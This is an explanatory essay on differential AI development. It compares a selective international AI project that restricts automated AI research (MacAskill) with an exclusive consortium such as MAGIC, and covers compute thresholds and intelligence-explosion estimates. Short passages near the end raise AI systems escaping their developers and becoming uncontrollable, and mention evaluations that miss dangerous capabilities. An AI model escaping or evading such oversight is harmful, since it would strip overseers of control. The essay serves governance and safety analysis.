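# International AI projects and differential AI development: whether a joint project could slow dangerous capabilities relative to safety work

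## What differential development means, and what an international AI project is

Differential AI development is a strategy for changing the order in which advances in AI arrive, so that safety methods and protective uses come before the capabilities that make them necessary. An international AI project is an organisation that several governments fund and oversee, and that builds AI systems or does AI research itself. Several writers have proposed such a project partly as a way to carry out this strategy. The project would hold back dangerous AI development elsewhere and be selective about what it built.

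Timing is central to differential development, because a method for controlling a powerful AI system is worth little if it arrives a year after the system does. Nuclear weapons are a mild example. Permissive action links, the coded locks that stop an unauthorised person from arming a warhead, only began to reduce that risk in the 1960s. Even then, as Anders Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development*, the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to fit them for many years, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg argues that safety features added late often do nothing, because everything around them is already settled.

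Going slower does not fix this by itself. If all AI work, including safety research, ran at half speed, every advance would come later but in the same order. MichaelA (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, gives three reasons someone might want a major advance to come in 50 years rather than 5. It might then follow some other development (ordering), come in smaller steps (gradualness), or simply be further away (distance). A general slowdown certainly delays advances, but it changes their order only if the work that people want first continues at its old pace.

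### Bostrom's definition and Ord's weaker version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. He defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen reproduces the passage and argues with it line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

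Bostrom argued that governments can influence how fast each technology is developed, and so perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, they could speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He was responding to the common belief that somebody will build any technology that is feasible and profitable, so trying to steer development is futile. He accepted most of this. Bans are not fully effective, especially when a technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single escape would defeat a ban on self-replicating nanobots.

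In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom stated a stronger form of the belief, the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He replied that the conjecture does not determine when a technology arrives, who develops it or in what circumstances (quoted at length in the EA Forum introduction *Differential technological development*). He also noted that scientists raise the futility objection against budget cuts but almost never against budget increases, although it should count equally against both.

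Self-serving bias may explain that, but Bostrom offered a second explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger total harm to everyone. A country that expects another to build it anyway will treat the harm as unavoidable and take the benefit. If every country reasons this way, they all suffer the harm. The reasoning fails only if the countries decide together or one of them can stop the rest, which is the main reason people who want to change the order in which AI technologies are developed want several governments to act together.

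Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. Public opposition has plausibly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential, mostly by making them expensive to develop. Sandberg's survey of past attempts at bans supports a middle position. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and most countries prohibited human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted anyway. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because code spreads easily. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the incentives to get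 it are strong, or when many parties have a say. None of the bans in the survey was completely effective. Frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far, meets conditions from both lists, because training takes huge data centres but a great many people want the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord asks for less than Bostrom did. He thinks preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but speeding up protective ones can help even if nobody slows the risky ones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he gave the example of metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and matches it against known pathogens. Ord thinks a mature version might cost about £100 a sample. A hospital in Wuhan with it could have learnt within a day that it was dealing with an unknown virus whose closest match was SARS.

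Ord's version is much easier to carry out. Sandberg points out that a protective technology needs only one willing funder, even if all the others misjudge it, whereas holding back a dangerous one requires everyone to abstain. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, add that slowing a technology down is somewhat adversarial, since many people are earnestly trying to build it and delay has real downsides. But acceleration alone works only where the protective technology can get ahead of the dangerous one. If both speed up by the same amount, they still arrive in the same order.

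### When reordering works, and who decides what is dangerous

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, set two conditions for the strategy. Somebody must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and somebody must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible, which is a modest claim, and they present the approach as one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance of innovation. (The journal version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, drops Bostrom's term altogether.)

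The most useful addition by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues is to divide "beneficial" technologies into three kinds. In the summary they posted with the preprint, a *safety technology* modifies the risky technology itself, a *defensive technology* lowers the risk without modifying that technology, and a *substitute technology* delivers similar benefits with less risk. Carbon capture on a coal plant is a safety technology, and solar power is a substitute.

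Solar power is also the best evidence that deliberate reordering can succeed in peacetime. People backed it while it was still uncompetitive because they worried about fossil fuels running out, and later about pollution and climate. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module then fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to roughly a tenth (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107), so the effect of early support compounded. The Manhattan and Apollo projects also sped up their technologies, probably by a decade or more, but Sandberg calls them bad examples because rivalry between states drove them and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

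Anticipating a technology's effects is harder. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks foresight is more reliable when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology (anyone who knew the energy in a nuclear reaction could foresee the bomb), when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. AI is an extremely general-purpose technology, and Sandberg warns that the strategy is less likely to work for such technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed.

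Nielsen asks whether "differential technological development" is a useful category at all. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make an American first strike more likely because it would weaken Soviet retaliation. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others find them just as obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to influence people's minds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side.

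Bostrom's own 2002 list is a better example than any of these. He put superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to speed up, because it would help the world cope with nanotechnology. Nielsen remarks that few people today would classify it that way, and he wonders how far such judgements just follow whatever risk people happen to be discussing. He does not abandon differential development, but he wants independent and varied assessors to re-evaluate these judgements regularly. That requirement would be demanding for any body with the power to decide which AI work is dangerous.

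### What can move within AI

AI as a whole is hard to classify as dangerous or beneficial, so applying Bostrom's strategy to it means breaking it into parts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call the AI-specific version of the strategy *differential AI development*. Four things can be sped up or slowed down.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples of the dangerous capabilities people want to delay: a superintelligent agent with wide powers in the real world, and a language model that can explain how to make a bioweapon. His Forethought note, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), proposes that an international project restrict only the most dangerous capabilities.

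Protective applications are uses of AI that help people deal with risks, such as forecasting tools or software that helps governments find agreements they could all accept. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call developing these sooner *differential application development*. They expect a negotiation tool to have very little effect on how soon powerful AI arrives, because such tools are far from core AI research. They worry more that the effort may achieve nothing. A subsidy may merely displace private money if the market would have funded the application anyway, and a year of progress in general AI may make the work obsolete. So they favour applications that the market neglects, or a push timed for when even a short lead would matter.

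The same authors use *differential paradigm development* to mean helping a safer AI design become dominant over a riskier one. They compare two ways to make an AI agent. One uses ordinary software to call a language model step by step, which leaves a readable text record. The other trains the whole agent end to end on results, so much of its planning may happen in a form nobody can read. Early choices between designs could last, because later developers build on what already exists. But one design may win for technical reasons regardless of anyone's preferences, rich companies may outspend the backers of any rival approach, and advancing a paradigm may speed up AI in general more than advancing a single application would.

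The fourth is safety research, which is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend and on testing whether they do. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea to safety research under the name *differential intellectual progress*. As quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group, they wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of AI safety to outpace progress on capability. They chose the broader word "intellectual" because some of the work they thought necessary, such as decision theory, is not technology. Some safety research also makes AI more capable.

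A foundation or a single government can bring forward applications, paradigms and safety research by funding them. Delaying a capability that companies badly want to build requires the power to forbid it, usually in more than one country.

### Compute, AGI and the automation of AI research

A rule that forbids some AI development has to define what it covers. Most proposals start with *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to make a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion adjustable values that learns from 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,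 or a six followed by 24 zeros.

A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which special rules apply. It is practical because developers can estimate the compute a model will need before training starts, and very large runs cost so much that only a handful of organisations can attempt them. But compute doesn't measure what the model learns to do. A model for cancer screening and a model for designing pathogens could take the same amount of compute, and better algorithms let later developers train more capable models with the same amount.

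*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work people do. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adds that it must do so more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which he notes is a much stricter definition than some others use.

*AI R&D automation* is a narrower capability than AGI. It means AI systems doing the research, engineering and chip design that produce better AI systems. An AI could do all of that without being able to work as a surgeon or a plumber, so this capability may well come before AGI. MacAskill considers it the most worrying capability because it creates a feedback loop. The supply of skilled people limits the pace of research while people do it, but once AI does the work, each improvement also improves the researchers. Progress could then become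 extremely fast, which is called an *intelligence explosion*, and safety work that was two years behind schedule might have only weeks to catch up.

### What counts as an international project

MacAskill defines an international AGI project as one that several countries' governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, with the aim of developing AGI and then superintelligence. The broader term *international AI project* also includes joint bodies that do AI research without aiming at AGI. To count, an organisation must do technical work, which an inspectorate does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks what states do with nuclear material but does not build power stations for them.

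A treaty can also restrict AI development without a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The agreement includes verification because the parties do not trust each other. It aims to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. A treaty can be combined with a project, as in MacAskill's plan, which includes a draft treaty to found the project.

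Not every joint project is meant to slow AI development. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) argue that a partnership of what they call AI bridge powers could feasibly build frontier models and is essential for protecting its members' sovereignty. By itself, such a partnership adds another frontier developer. Whether a joint project changes the order of advances depends on what it builds and what it can stop others from building.

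Proposals for an international AI project fall into three types. A *selective project* has exclusive rights over only the most dangerous kinds of AI development. An *exclusive project* is the only body allowed to develop any AI beyond a set level. A *safety-only project* funds or performs safety research and leaves capability development to others. Under a selective project, a company could train a very large model for cancer screening, perhaps with inspectors on site. Under an exclusive project, the company would have to leave that work to the project if the model passed the set level. A safety-only project would have no power over the company's work.

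## The case for a project that restricts only the most dangerous capabilities

In January 2026, William MacAskill published a Forethought note arguing for an international AI project that restricts only the most dangerous capabilities. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than the organisation's usual publications, and as part of a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue. He objects that earlier plans for such a project, including his own, usually require all frontier AI development to happen inside it, and often use a compute threshold to define the frontier. That would stop a company from building an AI that designs pathogens, but it would also stop the company from building the world's best forecasting system, which governments might badly want by then.

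MacAskill wants the project to limit capabilities that pose major risks, leave alone those that generally benefit society, such as cancer screening, and encourage those that help people deal with the risks. The main difficulty is deciding what to limit, and he would mainly limit the automation of AI R&D.

### Why AI research is the capability to restrict

MacAskill ranks AI R&D automation above more obvious candidates, such as help with bioweapons, because he thinks it leads to most of the other dangers. People can probably control AI systems somewhat weaker than AGI but may not be able to control superintelligence. If AI does the research, they might have very little time between the two to learn how. Institutions would also face many new technologies with little time to respond. And a small lead could become decisive. If one developer is three months ahead of another, and automation makes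 its research ten times faster before the rival reaches the same point, those three months are worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Many people now share the worry. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe much the same three harms in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the US government to require tests for automated R&D alongside tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

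MacAskill overstates one point when he writes that extremely rapid technological change happens *only* because AI automates AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade even if AI never starts improving itself in a feedback loop, provided it can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. An AI that is excellent at chemistry or materials science would contribute to that progress, and a selective project would mostly not restrict it. So restricting AI R&D could delay this rapid technological change, but it would not prevent it.

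### Would a shortage of compute stop the feedback?

The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that automated research would lead to explosive progress. Because new chip factories and data centres take years to build, the dispute is mainly about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

The loop could draw on very many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's. But good ideas get harder to find, which works against the loop.

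They measure the balance with a number called *r*, which equals λ/β. Here λ is how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with A, the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

The value of r comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by the end a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five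 weeks.

This calculation does not account for limits on compute and data. The estimates of r are also imprecise, and for two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1.

Sceptics reply that AI research is an experimental science. Two million automated researchers can propose a great many changes to a training method, but testing those changes requires chips. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, a developer can make up for scarce compute with more labour. If σ is below 1, scarce compute caps progress however much labour the developer adds.

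*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute between 2014 and 2024 as it became cheaper relative to staff. With raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. But σ was about zero when the input was the number of near-frontier experiments, which means extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a single FLOP has become much cheaper, while an experiment at the scale of the largest models has become much more expensive.

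Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They took the ratio of research compute to training compute from a report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio varied.

Other sceptics borrow σ from elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson works out what that would imply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the standard formula, with equal weight on compute K and labour L, the pace of progress is

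Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. The labour term shrinks to nothing, and Y can never exceed 2^(1/0.4), or about 6. In other words, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could only make AI software improve six times as fast as it does now.

Davidson finds a ceiling that low implausible. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every layer of the software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Economists also estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas in an explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. His best argument is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which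 sharply reduced the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run. Even so, he put the chance of an explosion at only 10–40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

The dispute has since moved to *scale-dependent* algorithms, which help a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that a few of these account for much of the measured progress. If so, past gains came partly from larger runs, and future gains would be smaller once compute stopped growing.

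Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concedes the point but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare models that are only months or a year apart. In his invented example, a company uses 10^25 FLOP for its 2025 model and 3 × 10^25 for its 2026 model. With the 2025 algorithms it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. This correction is bigger than it seems, because growth rates depend on the logarithms of these ratios. It would cut r by about a quarter, so an r of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9. According to the EA Forum's summary of Ho and Whitfill's article, allowing for compute as an input also cuts the effective returns, roughly threefold, to below 1.

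In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the loop already is. They measure AI capability in points on an index of benchmark results, and calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, even using the fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

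In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about an international AGI project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only explosion would be relatively muted.

Davidson's case for restricting AI R&D holds up better than one might expect if the intelligence explosion is muted. Even at the ceiling he dismisses as too low, AI software would improve six times as fast as it does now, and safety researchers who expected two years to solve a problem would have four months. A muted explosion would most weaken his claim about power, since a small lead is much less likely to become decisive if the leader's progress soon levels off.

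### The rule and its two versions

Under MacAskill's rule, the project has a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI with dangerous capabilities. These capabilities are meaningfully automating machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, and producing another potentially catastrophic technology, such as an engineered pathogen. The draft treaty in his companion Forethought note sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP and lets the project change it. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it after training on about 170 trillion tokens.

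He suggests two ways to write this into law. In the permission version, a company must ask permission before any run above the threshold. It gets permission if the project trusts it and it agrees to accept oversight and not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI R&D. The prohibition version forbids anyone outside the project to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves the automation of AI R&D, but doesn't require anyone to ask permission.

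MacAskill calls the permission version more restrictive and the prohibition version riskier. Permission depends largely on what a company intends, whereas the prohibition depends on what the finished system can do, which developers often learn only during or after training. A company could therefore break the prohibition by accident, or keep every promise it made to get permission and still end up with a capable research agent. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Under the permission version, the body that approves each large training run would have that power.

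MacAskill thinks enforcement looks feasible because very few companies can afford training runs of this size. The project could test a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, and a company might have to employ some of the project's supervisors. Violators could lose the right to train further models or go to prison. A company that broke the rules would have to hide the work from auditors and potential whistleblowers, even though it could make large profits legally from AI that does no AI research.

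He does not think the law has to list every forbidden capability, since financial fraud is illegal even though no law can specify all the conditions under which it occurs. One reader of the note doubted that anybody could draw a clear line around automated AI research. The comparison with fraud is also limited, because courts mostly deal with fraud after it has happened and can often make the culprit repay the victims. With a self-improving AI, inspectors would have to recognise the offence before the company put the system to work.

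### Two companies and one threshold

A rule based only on compute would treat two companies alike if each planned a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, even if they were building very different systems. Suppose one will train a forecasting system on news archives, official statistics and old questions whose answers are now known. The other will train an AI research agent, rewarding it for making other models train faster.

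Under the permission version, the forecasting company submits its plan, accepts supervisors and gets approval. The research company is refused, and only the project can do that work. Under the prohibition version, both companies can start, but the research company breaks the law once its agent meaningfully improves the automation of AI R&D.

Suppose auditors test the forecasting system halfway through training and find that it has become good at machine-learning engineering because it learned to write code to analyse its data. The company never wanted this capability, but the project must still decide whether to halt the run. If it does, the world gets the forecasting system late or not at all.

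The research company could more easily shrink its training run to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and then neither version would apply, whatever the agent can do. This worry is realistic because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The project could lower the threshold, but then it would have to inspect more companies, and MacAskill's confidence in close oversight depends on there being only a handful to oversee.

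His own premise of a software explosion makes this worse, because such an explosion is rapid progress without more chips. The compute needed to train a dangerous research agent would therefore fall fastest when the rule mattered most. If the compute sceptics are right, a fixed threshold would hold up better, but there would also be less reason to want one.

The draft treaty also restricts only the training of research agents, so that rule would not stop a company from running as many copies of its existing agents as its chips allowed. By May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved.

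### Artificial wisdom

MacAskill's plan would restrict AI research, but he also wants governments to speed up AI that helps people cope with rapid change. He names five kinds. Forecasting systems would help decision-makers anticipate events, including which capabilities AI is about to acquire. Policy systems would set out possible responses and their likely effects. Systems for ethical deliberation would help people reason about new problems, such as whether digital minds can be sentient, or quickly combine the preferences of far more people than governments can normally consult. Negotiating systems would look for trades and treaties that benefit every side. AI tutors would help officials and the public keep up with rapid changes in technology and geopolitics.

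He calls these capabilities *artificial wisdom*. Ideally, AI would become superhuman at them, as it already is at chess and Go, before anyone built more general or more dangerous systems.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, because a program always finds out whether it won and can play again at once. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in work that AI can easily check, such as software development and mathematics, with slower progress in messier areas. Much of AI research is easy to check, unlike ethical deliberation, so without intervention AI would probably become good at AI research first, which is the reverse of the order MacAskill wants. That is a good reason to subsidise artificial wisdom, but it also means the subsidies might not achieve much.

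MacAskill lists four ways to fund work on helpful capabilities. Governments could give grants or subsidies to companies that do this work, or award prizes to those that succeed. They could also make *advance market commitments*, which are promises to pay a set amount for access to an AI once it reaches an agreed standard, perhaps on a technical benchmark. Or the international project could build helpful systems itself.

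Prizes and advance commitments suit forecasting, because anyone can compare a forecast with what later happened, and the public pays only for results. Ethical advice has no comparable score, so grants or direct building would probably work better there. Of these four funding methods, only direct building requires a joint project. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider prizes, advance commitments, tax incentives and compute allocations anyway, both for safety research and for beneficial uses such as finding treatments for neglected diseases.

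### What the selective approach would gain and risk

MacAskill argues that, compared with a blanket ban, this approach would mainly help decision-makers keep up for longer. Tools that improve human judgement would be most useful in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, as AI outpaces people. He also expects less resistance from industry, because companies could still do cutting-edge research outside the project and profit from it. With subsidies and the chance to buy a share of the project, some might end up better off than they are now.

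Other countries would have less reason to race, because they would get many advanced AI systems anyway and would have more to lose by upsetting the arrangement. Some capabilities even benefit a country when its rivals have them. For example, the United States gains if a rival uses AI to find a treaty that suits both countries.

The argument about racing is hard to reconcile with the rest of the note. If a small lead in automated AI research can become decisive, the project would withhold the capability a rival most needs, and better forecasts and medical AI would do little to make up for that. The same objection applies to MacAskill's claim that companies would have little incentive to cheat. Such rewards would work best on governments and companies that do not expect an intelligence explosion. The project would have to deter the ones that do, which would be the most dangerous.

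MacAskill concedes two technical risks. The restrictions might miss a capability that turns out to be dangerous, and outsiders might turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, for instance by *fine-tuning* it, which means briefly training it further on specialised data. If the forecasting company published its model, anyone could try to teach it AI research using a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below any threshold.

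He accepts that these problems may be too difficult to solve, and in his summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he says he is uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible. But he thinks the helpful capabilities could be valuable enough to justify slightly more risk from the dangerous ones.

### More compute in exchange for the ability to pause

The companion note describes the organisation that would hold the monopoly. MacAskill models it on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global system of communications satellites. The new organisation would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence.

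The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (nine democracies, in his best guess). These decisions include deploying a model and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but the draft treaty does not list starting or pausing a training run among them. Two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general policy on scaling up, but the United States could set the pace within that policy.

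The other founders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. MacAskill wants these mainly in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. He suspects the United States would refuse, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Either arrangement might stop a takeover, but would be poorly suited to a country that only wanted three more months of safety testing.

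The project would also fund much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, for example three or ten times larger. MacAskill admits that this would speed AI up, but he would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control by the developers, including the ability to stop and start. With a decisive lead, the project could pause for a few months when a pause was most valuable. He thinks that would be late in development, once AI systems can do research. Developers could then put enormous numbers of them to work on safety, so a month of delay would produce much more safety work than a month of delay now.

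Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough estimate of the project's lead. They assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. If outsiders improved their algorithms at that rate but could not enlarge their training runs, a run three times larger would put the project about a year ahead, and a run ten times larger about two years. If outsiders also kept enlarging their runs four- or fivefold a year, as developers have since 2010, the leads would shrink to about five months and ten or eleven months. An intelligence explosion outside the project would shorten them further. The trade is therefore worthwhile only if the project can hold others back and its leaders actually pause, because larger runs without a pause would only bring AGI forward.

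The companion note is also inconsistent about what outsiders may do. In its summary, member countries agree to ban *all* frontier training runs outside the project, but in the detailed version they agree to stop training frontier models *for AI R&D*. Under the draft treaty, a company outside the project could train above 10^27 FLOP with approval and oversight. But the oversight checks only for the ability to automate AI R&D, not for engineered pathogens, which MacAskill's rule covers elsewhere.

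The narrow wording of the ban would let the forecasting company continue, while the broad wording would force it to stop and make the plan an exclusive project of the kind MacAskill set out to improve on, without the advantages he claims for industry. He says his earlier proposals lacked the idea of differential development, so the broad wording may be left over from them. The broad wording would be much easier to enforce, though, because inspectors would only have to measure compute.

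## The case for putting all frontier development in one project

In the earlier example, auditors discovered only halfway through training that a forecasting system had become good at machine-learning engineering. Supporters of an exclusive project expect many such surprises. They argue that if nobody can predict which dangerous capabilities a large model will acquire, the safe rule is to choose a level that seems harmless and let only one closely supervised project go beyond it.

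Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil make this argument against AI companies' own safety policies in *Taking control* (2023), but it applies equally to MacAskill's selective project. The companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards if they find any. Miotti and Wasil object that this requires a complete list of dangerous capabilities and reliable tests for all of them, and that neither exists. People often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. Kinniment and colleagues have since found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which supports the objection.

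Having fewer developers could also mean fewer training runs that might produce unexpected dangerous capabilities. As an invented example, suppose companies start 20 frontier training runs a year, each with an independent 2% chance of producing such a capability. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. For a single project that starts two runs a year, the chance is about 4%, and all its inspectors can watch those two runs. A project that covered only some frontier development could achieve a similar reduction only if it recognised the dangerous runs beforehand.

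Allowing an uncontrollable model is also a worse mistake than blocking a harmless one, because it could do permanent damage, whereas blocking a harmless model delays its benefits. Still, developers have some idea of what they are building. A company that rewards an AI agent for making other models train faster will probably get a research agent, and a selective rule can catch that. The extra delays from a general cap are therefore worthwhile only in cases that nobody foresees.

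### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) first described the exclusive project in full in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They argued that an AI system might improve so quickly during training that an audit afterwards would come too late. MAGIC's supervisors would therefore watch each training run and abort it if they saw signs of danger, just as governments regulate biological weapons before anyone engineers one. Supervising every run this way is practical only if all the runs happen in one place.

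The proposal has four features: exclusivity, a focus on safety, security and collective support. Exclusivity means nobody outside MAGIC could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud providers to block larger runs and would later also control the supply of AI chips. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens would reach that cap. MacAskill's threshold, 10^27 FLOP, is a thousand times higher.

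MAGIC's focus on safety is explicitly a form of differential technological development. MAGIC would restrict today's method of training large models whose inner workings nobody understands, and develop designs that are easier to interpret and have known limits. It would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and only then slowly make them more capable. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to the restrictions on leaded petrol, which gave a less competitive alternative time to improve.

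They admit that there is little evidence for safer designs so far, and that proposed designs cannot compete with ordinary models given more compute. Their most basic argument that such designs are possible is that humans are human-level systems and do not single-handedly cause human extinction, which falls far short of showing that a language model can be provably safe.

Security would be comparable to a nuclear weapons programme's. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups, and they would promise not to join similar projects after leaving. Even safety research could be dangerous if it leaked. For example, if MAGIC learnt to make a smaller opaque model as capable as a larger one, somebody could use the method to make the largest opaque models far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its results before sharing them, even with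 researchers in member countries.

The last feature, collective support, means any country could join and share the benefits. Wide membership would make the moratorium more effective, though only a carefully selected group could do the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

### How the cap would change the order of advances

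Companies that race each other do only as much safety research as they can fit in before the next model. Under the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the next increase in capability would wait until the safety work was finished. With no rival close behind, the project could spend two years studying a single model. Safety research could continue while capabilities stood still, whereas a general slowdown would delay both.

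Capabilities outside the project would still grow under a fixed compute cap, however. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap began. To hold capabilities constant, MAGIC would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower it over time, but each reduction would ban some work that had been legal a year earlier.

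An exclusive project could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress than one secretive institution, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise. Outside researchers could still work on fundamental problems, such as understanding how models compute their answers, but without access to MAGIC's largest models or unpublished results. Slower safety research would be tolerable only if capabilities were actually held back until it caught up.

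Another difficulty with exempting the project from its own cap is that, if the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, international ownership does not solve that problem. An AI system that can escape from a company can probably escape from a consortium. MAGIC would require proof of safety before each step, so the whole case depends on how strictly the project would apply that requirement.

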